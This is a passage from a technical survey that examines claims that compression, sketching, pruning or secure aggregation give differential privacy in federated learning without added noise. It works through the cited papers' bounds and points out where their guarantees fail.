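The first row is ordinary rounding, and every improvement on it increases the variance. At ε = 1.10 the variance is at least 4c² − x², so even the largest permitted entry has a typical error of about 1.7c. At ε = 0.10 the typical error is about 20c. For small ε, A is roughly 2c/ε, so halving ε quadruples the variance.

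When A = B, the compressor is the stochastic sign compressor from *Stochastic-Sign SGD*, which also satisfies DP if A is strictly larger than the clipping bound and doesn't depend on the data. The last condition matters in practice, as an older ternary compressor discussed by Jin and colleagues shows. It sends the sign of x with probability |x|/B and zero otherwise. This satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = c/B, although any non-zero output reveals the sign of x for certain. But in the original scheme the clients also send a scaling factor computed from their data, which destroys the guarantee.

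### The cost over a whole model

An update has d entries, and the client compresses each one independently. For a million entries with A = 2c, the values of ε sum to about 1.1 million. This assumes that replacing one example moves every entry from one end of the range to the other, and that the server then receives the most revealing output for every entry. The server is extremely unlikely to receive all of those outputs, and a finer method accounts for this.

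Jin and colleagues use Gaussian differential privacy, which has a single parameter μ. It means that telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling, from one random draw, whether a bell curve with standard deviation 1 has its centre at 0 or at μ. For large d, the ternary compressor has approximately

μ = 2√d · c / √(AB − c²).

The privacy loss now grows with the square root of d. For a million entries and μ = 1, which corresponds to ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the product AB must be about 4,000,000c², which gives each entry a typical error of 2,000c. Simply adding the ε values would require an error of about 450,000c for the same ε. Averaging over 10,000 clients still leaves an error of 20c per entry, 20 times the largest value any entry can have.

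Adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² = AB − c² to each entry gives the same μ as the ternary compressor. The compressor's variance is σ² + c² − x², which is always at least σ² and equals it only when x is c or −c. The compressor uses less bandwidth than sending the noisy numbers in full, but it needs essentially the same amount of randomness for privacy.

The number of entries sent can vary without changing μ or the variance, because both depend only on the product AB. In the table, the rows with A = 2c, B = 8c and with A = B = 4c have the same product. Over many entries, they give the same privacy and the same error, although a client using the first setting sends a quarter as many entries. Each sign it sends is more informative. This is what Jin and colleagues mean by breaking the tradeoff in their title.

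They also compare the compressor with SQKR, an earlier private quantizer that samples k entries of a vector and randomizes their signs jointly. The test used 1,000 users with vectors of 250 entries and matched the two methods in error and message size. An observer who accepts a 50% chance of wrongly answering D′ would wrongly answer D 6.8% of the time against SQKR at ε = 2, and 48.4% of the time against the ternary compressor, which is close to the 50% of blind guessing. However, they set k to 10, which is a poor choice for SQKR at this level of privacy. By the error formula in their paper, SQKR's squared error would be about 2,000 times smaller with k = 2. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the methods compare when both are well tuned.

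In training, a client usually compresses the average gradient of a batch of b examples, and one example contributes only 1/b of it. Jin, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *TernaryVote*, extend the analysis to this case. The original result doesn't carry over directly, because the other examples can push the average close to −c. A 1 is already improbable there, so a given shift in the average changes its probability by a larger factor. For a single entry their guarantee works out to

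ε = ln(1 + 2c/(b(A − c))),

provided that B is larger than A + c. With A = 2c, a batch of one gives the familiar 1.10 and a batch of 32 gives about 0.06.

The improvement applies only to single records. At user level, all the examples in the batch may change together, which brings ε back to 1.10. Privacy also weakens during training because μ grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred rounds at μ = 0.1 each give a total of μ = 1.

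### Rounding to a random set of levels

The randomized quantization mechanism (RQM) of Youn and colleagues keeps a finer grid and randomizes which of its levels are available. It treats each entry as follows:

1. The client extends the range from [−c, c] to [−c − Δ, c + Δ] and places m evenly spaced levels on it.
2. It always keeps the two outermost levels and keeps each of the others with probability q.
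3. It rounds x at random to one of the two nearest levels that remain, with the usual probabilities, so that the result equals x on average.

Suppose c = 1, Δ = 1, m = 5 and q = 0.5. The levels are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If x = 1 and the client has kept level 1, x stays where it is. Otherwise the client rounds it either up to 2 or down to the next level it has kept, which can be as far away as −2. Working through all the cases gives these probabilities:

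| Output | When x = 1 | When x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.2% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 4.2% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| −1 | 4.2% | 50.0% |
| −2 | 3.1% | 30.2% |

The largest ratio is 12, so ε = ln 12, or about 2.5. This privacy again comes with added variance. Ordinary rounding on this grid would leave x = 1 unchanged, whereas RQM's output for x = 1 has a variance of 0.875.

Youn and colleagues prove a general bound for one entry:

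ε ≤ ln(2(1 − q)²(1 + c/Δ)) + m · ln(1/(1 − q)).

The bound grows in proportion to the number of levels and becomes infinite if Δ = 0. For the main experimental setting, with m = 16, q = 0.42 and Δ = c, the bound is about 9.0, and the exact formula for the output probabilities gives about 5.5. A value of 5.5 is a weak guarantee, since the probability of an output can change by a factor of about 240, and it covers only a single number from a single client, while a model has many such numbers.

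The theorem covers an attacker who reads each client's message, but the experiments assume more protection, with a trusted aggregator that passes only the sum of the messages to the server. Youn and colleagues compare RQM with the Poisson binomial mechanism, which Chen, Özgür and Kairouz proposed in 2022 and which also uses random encoding without a separate noise step. In that mechanism, the client tosses several biased coins, each with probability 1/2 + θx/c of heads, and reports the number of heads.

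The privacy comparison used Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two output distributions are. Its parameter α sets how heavily rare but revealing outputs count, and in the limit of infinite α it yields the ordinary ε. With 16 levels for both mechanisms and θ = 0.25, RQM had the lower divergence, and its advantage increased with α. RQM's ε is also lower when calculated directly for one client. It is 5.5, while the other mechanism's fifteen coin tosses, each with a probability of heads between 0.25 and 0.75, give ε = 15 · ln 3, or about 16.5. As the number of clients grew, the two mechanisms' divergences became similar.

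On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, three versions of RQM had higher accuracy and lower divergence than the Poisson binomial mechanism. The most accurate version used a smaller extension of the range, Δ = 0.66c, with q = 0.33. All three were less accurate than training on clipped gradients without a privacy mechanism. The divergences are for a single coordinate, and Youn and colleagues leave the theory for whole vectors to future work. The comparison is good evidence that RQM is the better mechanism at these settings, but it doesn't give a privacy guarantee for the trained model.

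### Where other designs fall short

Wang and Gursoy (2023), in *QMGeo*, let each input reach distant levels in another way. The client first decides whether to go down or up, with the usual stochastic rounding probabilities. It then moves a random number of levels in that direction, and long moves are exponentially less likely than short ones. A value strictly between two levels can reach every level on the grid. For one entry and R levels, they derive

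ε = ln(1 − (1 − p)^(R−1)) − ln(p(1 − p)^(R−2)),

where a larger p makes long moves rarer. Eight levels and p = 0.5 give ε of about 4.8.

This formula doesn't follow from the procedure as defined, because the derivation assumes an even chance of rounding in either direction at both ends of the range. If a value lies exactly on a level, the usual probabilities are 1 and 0, so the client can round it in only one direction. The lowest permitted value therefore always produces the lowest level and the highest always produces the highest, so the server can tell these two inputs apart with certainty. Such inputs are likely, because clipping moves every entry outside the range exactly to one end of it.

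A wider range alone would not solve the problem, because a value on an interior level can also move in only one direction. The client would have to take the other direction with some minimum probability. Wang and Gursoy found almost no loss of accuracy in experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They reported privacy losses of 0.564 and 1.807 per round for two settings, and both figures depend on the same derivation.

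In *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*, the binomial noise added after rounding does nearly all the work. This noise is the number of heads in m fair coin tosses. The total variance per entry is

C² · (m/4 + 1/6)/s²,

where C is the clipping bound and s sets the number of levels. The m/4 comes from the coin tosses and the 1/6 from rounding. In the most private setting tested on MNIST, s = 1 and m = 251, so the added noise accounts for about 99.7% of the variance.

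Even the small remainder counts towards privacy only if gradients are spread evenly within each rounding cell, as the paper assumes, but differential privacy has to hold without such an assumption. The total privacy loss over training is also large. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* reports 94.2% accuracy at ε = 1.72, but that ε is for a single round. Under the paper's own rule for combining rounds, the 1,000 rounds of training give a total ε of about 233, with δ = 0.1.

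A more recent quantizer gives a guarantee only for inputs in the same cell, the interval between two adjacent quantization levels. *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (Nguyen, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for devices that quantize with different numbers of bits. The quantizer sends the nearer level with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the farther one otherwise. Two inputs in the same cell can therefore produce the same two levels, with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^ε. Inputs in different cells share at most one level, so this bound does not hold for them.

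Even at ε = 0, which is nominally perfect privacy, a server using levels at multiples of 0.1 can therefore tell 0.25 from 0.42 every time, as it can with ordinary rounding. The guarantee does not cover pairs of values in different cells, and no finite ε could cover them.

As ε approaches 0, the error of Nguyen and colleagues' quantizer stays bounded, while the error of a rival method with Laplace noise grows without limit. They present this as an advantage, but the bounded error is a sign that their quantizer does not protect every pair of inputs in the range. At ε = 0, a private quantizer would have to treat every input in the range alike, so its output could not stay within one cell of the input. The rival's noise is large because it protects any two inputs in the whole range, which ran from −10 to 10 in their test.

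Zhang, Kui and colleagues (2026), in *Local Differential Privacy via Dynamic Quantization in Distributed Online Stochastic Optimization*, keep ordinary stochastic rounding and put its failures into δ. They prove that if two values differ by less than the distance between levels, rounding satisfies DP with ε = 0 and

δ = (difference between the values) / (distance between levels).

This result agrees with the δ of 0.5 calculated earlier for 0.20 and 0.25. It doesn't show that ordinary rounding protects privacy, because it excludes larger differences and δ can be close to 1.

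Zhang and colleagues study a network of devices that exchange messages without a server, and their guarantee holds against both the other devices and eavesdroppers. Each device receives a new data point in every round and averages over all the points it has collected, so each point's influence shrinks over time. The distance between quantization levels also shrinks so that training can converge, but it shrinks more slowly than a point's influence. The values of δ can therefore have a finite sum even over infinitely many rounds. This improves on the earlier quantizers they discuss, for which the guarantee over an unlimited number of rounds either became meaningless or had no finite bound.

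Yet their theorem only requires the sum to be at most 1, and δ = 1 guarantees no privacy. They point out that a larger initial distance between levels lowers δ. Lowering δ from 1 to 10⁻⁵ this way would require a distance 100,000 times larger, which would raise the bound on the rounding variance by a factor of ten billion.

### Dithering, and who knows the random seed

Dithering also makes rounding errors random, but the client and server share the randomness by using a common seed to generate the same offset V for each value. V is uniform over an interval as wide as the gap between adjacent levels. The client subtracts V, rounds to the nearest level and sends the result, and the server adds V back. With levels 0.1 apart, x = 0.23 and V = 0.04, the client rounds 0.19 to 0.2, and the server recovers 0.24. With V = −0.03, the client rounds 0.26 to 0.3, and the server recovers 0.27. The error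 is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 for every x.

Uniform noise gives poor differential privacy because it is bounded, so some outputs are possible for one input but impossible for another. But a Gaussian distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions of different widths, so if the client and server also draw the quantization cell's width at random from the right distribution, the error is exactly Gaussian. A different distribution of widths gives Laplace noise.

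*Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Ling, Shiu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to blocks of several entries at a time, which compresses better than treating each entry separately. In several dimensions, the cells of a grid have the wrong shape for Gaussian noise, so the client tries one offset after another until the error falls inside the right shape, then reports to the server which offset it used. In the full method, CEPAM, the client clips each update and quantizes it in this way, and the server averages the results.

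The noise protects only against people who don't know the offsets. The server knows them, so to it the message is deterministic rounding on a shifted grid. In the example with V = 0.04, the server can tell that x lies between 0.19 and 0.29, which rules out 0.42. It can't undo the rounding completely, but it learns far more than Gaussian noise would allow. DP against the server therefore fails for the same reason as with any deterministic compressor.

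Ling and colleagues state that their design assumes a trusted server, so its guarantee does not cover an honest-but-curious one. The design protects clients from each other and from anyone who obtains the finished model, since they see only averages. Each client shares a separate seed with the server, so a curious client can remove its own noise from the average but not the other clients' noise.

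In that setting, Ling and colleagues found that CEPAM was more accurate than other methods on MNIST, by 0.6 to 2.0% for a simple network and 0.4 to 1.0% for a convolutional one. Shiu and Ling (2026), in *Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism*, apply CEPAM to gradients instead of model changes, prove that training converges and report gains of 0.8 to 1.1%. Their version still needs the trusted server and the shared seeds.

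The ternary compressor and RQM protect against a server that reads every message, but only if the client keeps certain random choices secret. With the ternary compressor, the client can safely tell the server in advance which entries will be zero, because that does not depend on the data and the server will see the zeros anyway. But sharing the random number that decides between 1 and −1 would reveal whether x lies above or below a known threshold, and the guarantee would fail.

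### Is "without added noise" more than a choice of words?

One answer is that it is only a choice of words, because differential privacy depends on the probabilities of the outputs and not on how the client produces them. Take the ternary compressor with A = B = 2c. It sends a 1 with probability 1/2 + x/(4c). Now suppose that the client instead rounds x to −c or c in the ordinary way, which gives c with probability 1/2 + x/(2c), and then flips the sign with probability 1/4. The chance of a plus is

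(3/4)(1/2 + x/(2c)) + (1/4)(1/2 − x/(2c)) = 1/2 + x/(4c),

exactly as before. The second procedure plainly adds noise after rounding, yet no observer could tell it from the first. Jin and colleagues themselves note that a quantizer of this kind is equivalent to ordinary rounding followed by random sign flips. In CEPAM the rounding error is Gaussian noise for anyone without the seed.

Building the randomness into the quantizer makes a practical difference. A client that adds Gaussian noise and then drops entries at random to save bandwidth loses accuracy at both steps. If it keeps a quarter of the entries and scales them up by 4, the variance is 4σ² + 3x². The ternary compressor with the same privacy guarantee and the same share of entries has a variance of σ² + c² − x², about a quarter as much when σ is large. It also has only three possible outputs, so it avoids the numerical errors that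 affect continuous noise on real computers. Part of the gain may come from how the privacy guarantees are calculated. The guarantee for the Gaussian method doesn't count any privacy gained by dropping entries, and Jin and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would improve it.

Combining quantization and privacy noise in one design can give the same guarantee with less error or fewer bits, which matters most to an engineer choosing a private compressor. But the claim that compression protects privacy without extra error is about the compressors clients already use to save bandwidth, and making those private does add error. A client that already uses stochastic signs with A = c can obtain a differential privacy guarantee by raising A, but this adds A² − c² to the variance of every entry. At A = 2c, the increase is 3c², three times the largest variance from ordinary rounding.

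## Proofs that rely on randomness in the data or in training

The private quantizers in the previous section draw random numbers to hide the data. Other researchers have looked for randomness already present in federated learning. Gradients have scattered values, networks start from random weights, clients pick random batches of examples, and with secure aggregation the server sees each update only as part of a sum. If any of this could replace added noise, ordinary compression or ordinary training might satisfy differential privacy (DP).

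Randomness in the data or in training counts towards DP only if it meets two conditions. It must remain once the dataset is fixed, because DP compares the outputs of one particular dataset with those of a neighbouring one. The observer, who may have any background knowledge, must also be unable to find out the random choices.

### Count Sketch

Count Sketch compresses an update by adding entries together instead of dropping or rounding them. In *Privacy for Free*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) claim that it satisfies DP without added noise. In an earlier paper, *Enhancing the Privacy of Federated Learning with Sketching* (2019), the same group had conjectured this for models much larger than the sketch.

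A sketch is a table with t rows of k bins. In each row, a hash function assigns every position of the update to a bin, more or less at random, and another function gives the position a plus or minus sign. The client adds each entry, with its sign, to its bin. Take a single row of three bins and the update (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6, 0.05, 0.4). Suppose that positions 1 and 5 share a bin, as do 2 and 4, and 3 and 6, and that positions 2 and 5 have minus signs. The client sends

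(0.8 − 0.05, 0.3 − 0.6, 0.1 + 0.4) = (0.75, −0.3, 0.5).

To estimate an entry, the receiver looks up its bin and undoes the sign. The first entry comes out as 0.75, close to the true 0.8, but the fifth comes out as −0.75 instead of 0.05. Each additional row mixes the entries differently, and the receiver takes the median of the t estimates, which recovers large entries well. Adding sketches that use the same hash functions gives the sketch of the summed updates.

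Li and colleagues reason that the other entries in a bin hide any single entry, much as noise would. Their theorem assumes that every entry of the update is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that entries rarely exceed a bound α. In one of their experiments, the update had 7,850 entries and each row had 15 bins, so a bin added up about 523 entries. If the Gaussian assumption holds, such a total has a standard deviation of about 23σ, and changing one entry by two or three σ would be hard to notice.

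But the Gaussian draws are the data values themselves, so the gradient is no longer random once the dataset is fixed. The theorem also treats two updates as neighbours if they differ in a single entry, but replacing one training example usually changes nearly every entry, including the 522 that are supposed to hide the change in the remaining one.

The only remaining source of randomness is the hash functions. All clients must use the same ones for the server to be able to add their sketches, so a single client who colludes with the server can reveal them. To anyone who knows the hash functions, the sketch is a deterministic compressor and, like any other, does not satisfy DP.

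Keeping the hash functions secret would not be enough either. Bins and signs can be assigned in only finitely many ways, so each update has finitely many possible sketches. Every row contains each entry exactly once, so changing one entry to almost any other value gives an update that shares none of the original's possible sketches. In exact arithmetic, an observer with unlimited computing power could therefore tell the two updates apart, and DP has to hold against such observers. Even without computation, an observer can distinguish an update of all zeros, which always gives a sketch of all zeros, from an update with one non-zero entry, which never does.

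The theorem has trouble even on its own terms. With the best permitted value of a free constant, and d for the length of the update, its guarantee is

ε = t · ln(1/(1 − 2q)), where q = (α²/σ²) · k(k − 1)(1 + ln(d − k))/(d − 2),

and it applies only if q is below 1/2. Li and colleagues choose α so that 90% of the entries lie between −α and α, which for a Gaussian makes α about 1.64σ. With 7,850 entries and 15 bins, q is then about 0.72, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

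Their implementation gets around this by having each client draw a vector of Gaussian noise with the same spread as its gradient and append it to the gradient before sketching. With seven rows of 15 bins, the formula requires about 107,000 entries to reach ε = 1, so more than 90% of the entries would have to be noise. If a round still misses its target, the client also adds Laplace noise to the sketch. The experiments therefore don't test a sketch without added noise.

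In a footnote, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their proof has problems, which they don't name, and that their definition of local DP is weaker than the standard one. One problem is that the proof assumes a bin's total is very unlikely to exceed α, the bound on a single entry. In the experiment with 523 entries per bin, α is about 1.64σ, but the typical total is about 23σ. At the same nominal ε, they report test accuracy up to 50 percentage points higher than cpSGD, which quantizes gradients and then adds binomial noise. Without a valid proof, however, the two values of ε do not describe the same protection.

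Later work on private sketches relies only on added noise for privacy, not on the randomness of the hash functions. Pagh and Thorup (2022), in *Improved Utility Analysis of Private CountSketch*, consider vectors that differ by at most 1 in a single entry. This difference changes one bin in each of the sketch's t rows by at most 1, so the two sketches are at most √t apart, and Gaussian noise scaled to √t makes the sketch private. The privacy proof holds for any hash functions, including ones the observer knows. *Efficient Differentially Private F₀ Linear Sketching* (2020), which sketches sets to estimate how much they differ, likewise proves privacy for every fixed choice of hash functions.

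Pagh and Thorup also find that, up to a constant factor, the final error is the sketch's usual error plus the noise needed to protect the original vector directly. The noise in each bin grows with √t, but taking the median over t rows cancels that growth. Count Sketch therefore combines well with a privacy mechanism but does not replace one.

### Pruning as a substitute for noise

Huang, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-preserving Learning via Deep Net Pruning*, argue that pruning a layer of a network by magnitude is equivalent to adding DP noise. In their setting, devices send the activations of a hidden layer, which are the numbers the layer computes from an input, and pruning perturbs these activations. Their theorem does not cover gradients or model updates.

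A layer with m outputs computes f(x) = φ(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b a list of constants, and φ a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Pruning turns A into a sparser matrix Ã, and the layer then computes g(x) = φ(Ãx + b). Huang and colleagues assume that the weights in A are independent Gaussian draws and that the layer is wide enough. They prove that a third function h exists with two properties:

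- h satisfies (ε, δ)-DP,
- h(x) is close to g(x), in the sense that their root-mean-square difference is very likely to be below a chosen tolerance.

The function h multiplies each coordinate of the change due to pruning, (Ã − A)x, by a random number from a Laplace distribution, then adds the result to the unpruned output f(x). These random multipliers make h private, but the pruned layer g has none. For a fixed model and input, (Ã − A)x is a fixed vector, so g gives the same activations every time it receives that input.

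Being close to a private function does not make g private. For example, let s be a secret that is 0 or 1, and let the private function return 0.0001 · (s + z), where z is Laplace noise of scale 1. This function satisfies DP with ε = 1. The function 0.0001 · s typically differs from the private function by about 0.0001, but anyone who sees its output learns s with certainty.

The theorem relies on small numbers in much the same way. It requires weights with a standard deviation of order εδ/m², which is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for m = 1,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The theorem assumes inputs of length 1, so the term Ax is about as small. A layer that returned φ(b) for every input would also be extremely close to the pruned layer, and it would be perfectly private, so we can infer very little about what g reveals from closeness at this scale.

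Gaussian weights reasonably describe a network before training, but training then adjusts them to the data. In federated learning, the server and all the clients also hold a copy of the weights, so the observer already knows the outcome of the random draw. The definition of neighbours is also narrow, because two inputs count as neighbours only if their entries differ by at most 1 in total. The entries of a 784-pixel image scaled to length 1 can add up to 28, so replacing one image with another can easily exceed that limit.

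Huang and colleagues simulated a single layer to see how wide it must be for g and h to be close. For ε = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 10% of the weights pruned, the difference between g and h fell from about 0.07 at a width of 10 to about 0.009 at a width of 1,500. They conclude that a width of around 1,000 is enough in practice. But the simulation measures only how close g and h are, so it can't show that the pruned layer is private at any width.

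They also tried to reconstruct inputs from the activations of trained networks, and pruning protected against this attack better than noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount. The attacker in this test had the unpruned network but not the pruned one. A server that takes part in training a pruned model would normally know which weights were pruned, so it could invert the pruned network itself.

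### Whether pruning lowers the information bound

Chu and colleagues do not claim that pruning provides DP. They bound the mutual information between a client's gradient and its pruned update, which by definition averages over the data. In the single-round bound given earlier, the pruning rate p appears explicitly only in a term of at most 0.72 bits, while each gradient entry counted in r adds about 4.1 bits. The entries counted in r have a non-singular covariance matrix, so none of them is fixed or can be predicted exactly from the others by a linear formula.

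Pruning could still lower the bound a great deal if it lowers r. The gradient of a weight that is fixed at zero during training is also zero, so it never varies and doesn't count towards r. If all the weights in a million-weight model counted before, pruning 90% of them would take about 3.7 million bits off the bound. The term containing p would fall by 0.65 bits. The remaining 100,000 weights would still contribute about 409,000 bits per round, about the size of 17 uncompressed 32 × 32 colour images.

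The reduction depends on when the client prunes. In the training rule of Chu and colleagues, the client computes its gradient with the mask it received, takes a step and then applies its own new mask. Weights that only the new mask removes had varying gradients during the step, so they still count toward r. The extra privacy mask in PriPrune doesn't reduce r either, because the client applies it only to the message and r is defined using the gradient before this mask.

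Shrinking the model also doesn't necessarily reduce r. The gradients of large networks often vary in far fewer directions than there are weights. If the gradients of the million-weight model varied in only 10,000 directions, the gradients of the 100,000 weights left after pruning could still vary in that many, and r might stay the same.

Another term of the bound, 2Δ, has a more basic problem. Δ is the logarithm of |det Σ^(−1/2)|, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the r entries, so it depends on the scale of the gradient. Suppose a developer multiplies the error function by 1,000 and divides the learning rate by 1,000. Every training step and every message stays the same, so the messages leak exactly as much information as before. But each gradient entry is now 1,000 times as large, which lowers 2Δ by about 20 bits for each of the r entries. Repeating the change eventually makes the bound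 negative, but mutual information can't be negative. As stated, the formula therefore can't be a valid upper bound for gradients of every scale.

For T rounds, Chu and colleagues multiply the single-round bound by T. With 409,000 bits per round, the term in r alone would exceed the 12.3 million bits of a client's 500 images after about 30 rounds, and the bound would then no longer rule anything out. They report that the bound's trends agree with their reconstruction experiments, which is useful for comparing settings but doesn't establish how many bits a pruned update reveals.

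### Other clients' updates as noise

With secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates, so the other clients' contributions look like noise added to any one client's update. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) ask when this is enough for record-level DP. They treat all the datasets as fixed and count only the randomness in how clients sample their batches. This fits the definition of DP, because that randomness remains once the data are fixed, and the observer normally doesn't know which examples a client picked.

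They begin with a counterexample involving four clients. The updates of clients 1, 2 and 3 are all zero in the last quarter of their entries, but client 4's update is not. When client 4 replaces one training example, its entries in that quarter change. The server can read client 4's values exactly from the last quarter of the sum because the other clients add nothing there, however random the other three quarters are.

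The general condition uses the span of a set of vectors, which contains every vector that can be built by scaling and adding them. For example, the span of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) contains all vectors whose third entry is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that secure aggregation alone can provide DP with a meaningful δ only if the gradient of any possible replacement example lies in the span of the gradients that the clients already have. Otherwise, whenever the client samples the new example, the sum falls outside that span, which could never happen with the old data, so δ must be at least the probability of sampling that example. For a client with 1,200 images and a batch size of 32, this is 32/1,200, or about 2.7%, which is far too high for a useful guarantee.

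Ordinary batch sampling does not protect even a gradient inside the span. Each example enters the client's average with weight 1/B or not at all, so the sum can take only finitely many values. A new gradient almost always produces sums that were impossible without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary batch sampling does not give DP, regardless of the number of clients.

They obtain a positive result by changing the sampling. Each client includes all D of its examples and gives each gradient a random Gaussian weight with an average of 1/D. The sum is then Gaussian, with no gaps between its possible values, and privacy depends on how much it varies in each direction. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix measure the variance along its main directions, and the smallest belongs to the direction with the least randomness. Let Λ be the sum of the clients' smallest eigenvalues and C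 the clipping bound for gradients. The Rényi divergence of order α between the outputs of neighbouring datasets is then at most

(2αBC²/D² + αC²/((α − 1)D)) / (Λ − αC²/D),

where B sets the scale of the random weights, as a batch size would. Adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) converts this into an ordinary ε. More clients increase Λ and improve the guarantee. If Λ is no larger than C²/D, there is no guarantee at all.

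Large networks violate these conditions by a wide margin. A client's covariance matrix is built from D gradients, one per example, so it has at most D non-zero eigenvalues. If the model has more than D weights, the smallest eigenvalue is zero. This already happens with a 7,850-weight linear classifier for MNIST when the dataset is split among 50 clients with 1,200 images each.

A rough calculation shows how much the theorem requires even in the best case. Clipping limits a client's total variance to C², so if the variance is spread evenly over d directions, each direction has at most C²/d. With N clients, Λ is at most NC²/d, which exceeds C²/D only if N·D is larger than d. The clients together would need more examples than the model has weights, and their gradients would have to vary equally in every direction.

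Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for gradients confined to a smaller subspace. This version uses the smallest eigenvalue within the subspace, which may be well above zero. They consider it more realistic for large networks, whose gradients tend to concentrate in a small subspace during training. But DP covers every possible replacement example, so all their gradients would have to lie exactly in that subspace. Checking this even for the existing data would require collecting every client's individual gradients, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

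The four-client counterexample resembles everyday use of language models. The weights that represent a word can have a gradient of zero for every client who didn't type it. If only one client in a round typed an unusual surname, the sum for that surname's weights can equal that client's values.

Sparsification can also create the same situation. Suppose that 50 clients each send a random 1% of their entries, choosing the positions independently. The chance that none of the other 49 sends a given entry is 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%, so most of the values a client sends appear in the sum with nothing added to them. If the server also knows the random seeds used to choose the positions, it can tell which client sent each of these values. Clients can avoid this by all using the same positions.

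Any such guarantee needs clipping, which creates a further obstacle. If all the clients clip and use ordinary batches, the sum of the other clients' updates, which acts as the noise, is bounded. Some outputs are then possible under one dataset but impossible under its neighbour, as with uniform dithering.

Zhang and colleagues do add noise, but only in directions where the sum varies too little. This "water-filling" method works only with the Gaussian weights, which add randomness that ordinary training doesn't have. They tested it on MNIST with 50 clients, against two methods that add Gaussian noise in all directions. It was more accurate than the one that uses ordinary batches, but less accurate than the one that uses all the examples in every step. It was also the slowest of the three, because each client has to compute the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix.

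### The average leakage from a sum

The counterexample comes from an earlier study that reached a more favourable conclusion by asking an easier question. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, bound the mutual information between one client's update and the sum. With N clients, batch size B and gradients that vary in r directions, their bound for one round is

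C₀r/((N − 1)B) + (r/2)·log(N/(N − 1)),

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the distribution of the gradients.

The second term is what would remain if all the updates were Gaussian. In each direction, the other clients together supply N − 1 times as much variance as the one client. The standard formula for a signal in Gaussian noise then gives ½·log(1 + 1/(N − 1)) = ½·log(N/(N − 1)) bits. The first term covers the difference between real updates and Gaussian ones, and it shrinks as batches grow because an average over many examples is closer to Gaussian.

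The bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that all clients draw their data independently from the same distribution, so their gradients vary in the same directions and no client's update stands out as client 4's did. The second is that the entries of the gradient become independent after a linear transformation that removes their correlations, or else satisfy an alternative condition on the shape of their distribution. Elkordy and colleagues note that the models of training they cite to support independence assume a smooth error function. This excludes networks with common components such as ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

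One of their test models, a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 images, has 82,554 weights. If its gradient varied in all 82,554 directions, the second term for 50 clients would be

(82,554/2) · log₂(50/49) ≈ 1,203 bits per round.

They estimate that a CIFAR-10 image contains about 1,403 bits of information, so the bound would allow a single round to reveal most of an image. Lowering this term to one bit would take about 60,000 clients in the round. The true r is probably much smaller than the number of weights, and the bound shrinks in proportion. But the bound also grows with each round the client joins, and clients who collude with the server don't count towards N.

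Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage directly, by training a small neural network to detect dependence between a client's update and the sum. With more than 20 clients, each sending one gradient from a batch of 32 images, the estimate was below 2% of the information in the batch for MNIST and below 5% for CIFAR-10. The 5% limit is equivalent to 1.6 images. With federated averaging, the estimate was below 0.1% of the information in a client's whole dataset, a limit equivalent to one of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each client held. The estimator maximises a lower bound on the mutual information, so it can miss dependence that a better method would find.

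In one experiment, Elkordy and colleagues combined secure aggregation with Gaussian noise that the server adds to the sum. With 1,000 clients, the estimated leakage, measured by mutual information, was 0.046% at ε = 5,000 and 0.034% at ε = 5. Under DP, these settings are very different, because at ε = 5,000 one output can be e^5000 times as likely with a record as without it, which amounts to no protection in the worst case. Elkordy and colleagues use the result to argue for relying on many clients and very little noise, since accuracy stayed above 90% at ε = 5,000 and fell below 50% at ε = 10. Their argument depends on average leakage being an adequate measure of privacy.

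### What an average can promise one person

Low mutual information limits how often an observer can guess secrets correctly across a population. If a message reveals an average of 0.01 bits about a yes-or-no secret, and both answers are equally common, no method of guessing can be right for more than about 56% of people, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But the average can be this low even when messages fully reveal the secrets of a few people.

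Chance need not determine who those people are. In the example of the language model, the client with the unusual surname is exposed because of the surname and would be exposed again in the next round. If all clients are assumed to draw their data from one distribution, such people are rare enough to have little effect on the average, but the assumption doesn't protect them.

An average-case bound therefore applies to a person chosen at random from the assumed population, before anything is known about that person's data. Developers can use such a bound to decide how many clients to combine or how large to make the batches. It is less useful to people deciding whether to take part, because they know their own data. A patient with a rare disease, for example, has no reason to expect the average leakage. A DP guarantee is the same for that patient as for everyone else, because it must hold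 for every dataset.

Elkordy and colleagues suggest that future work study a weaker guarantee, in which (ε, δ)-DP holds with a probability of at least γ instead of always. If that probability referred to clients and γ were 0.999, up to 1,000 of a million users could be left without a guarantee. Judging by the counterexample, these would tend to be the users whose data is least like anyone else's.

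## Reconstruction experiments where the attacker ignores the compression

Ordinary compression has no formal guarantee behind it, so the case for it as a free defence rests largely on experiments. In the earliest ones, the attacker runs the search from the first section as if the compressed gradient φ(g) were the whole gradient, adjusting the dummy image x′ and label y′ to shrink

‖∇ℓ(x′, y′; w) − φ(g)‖².

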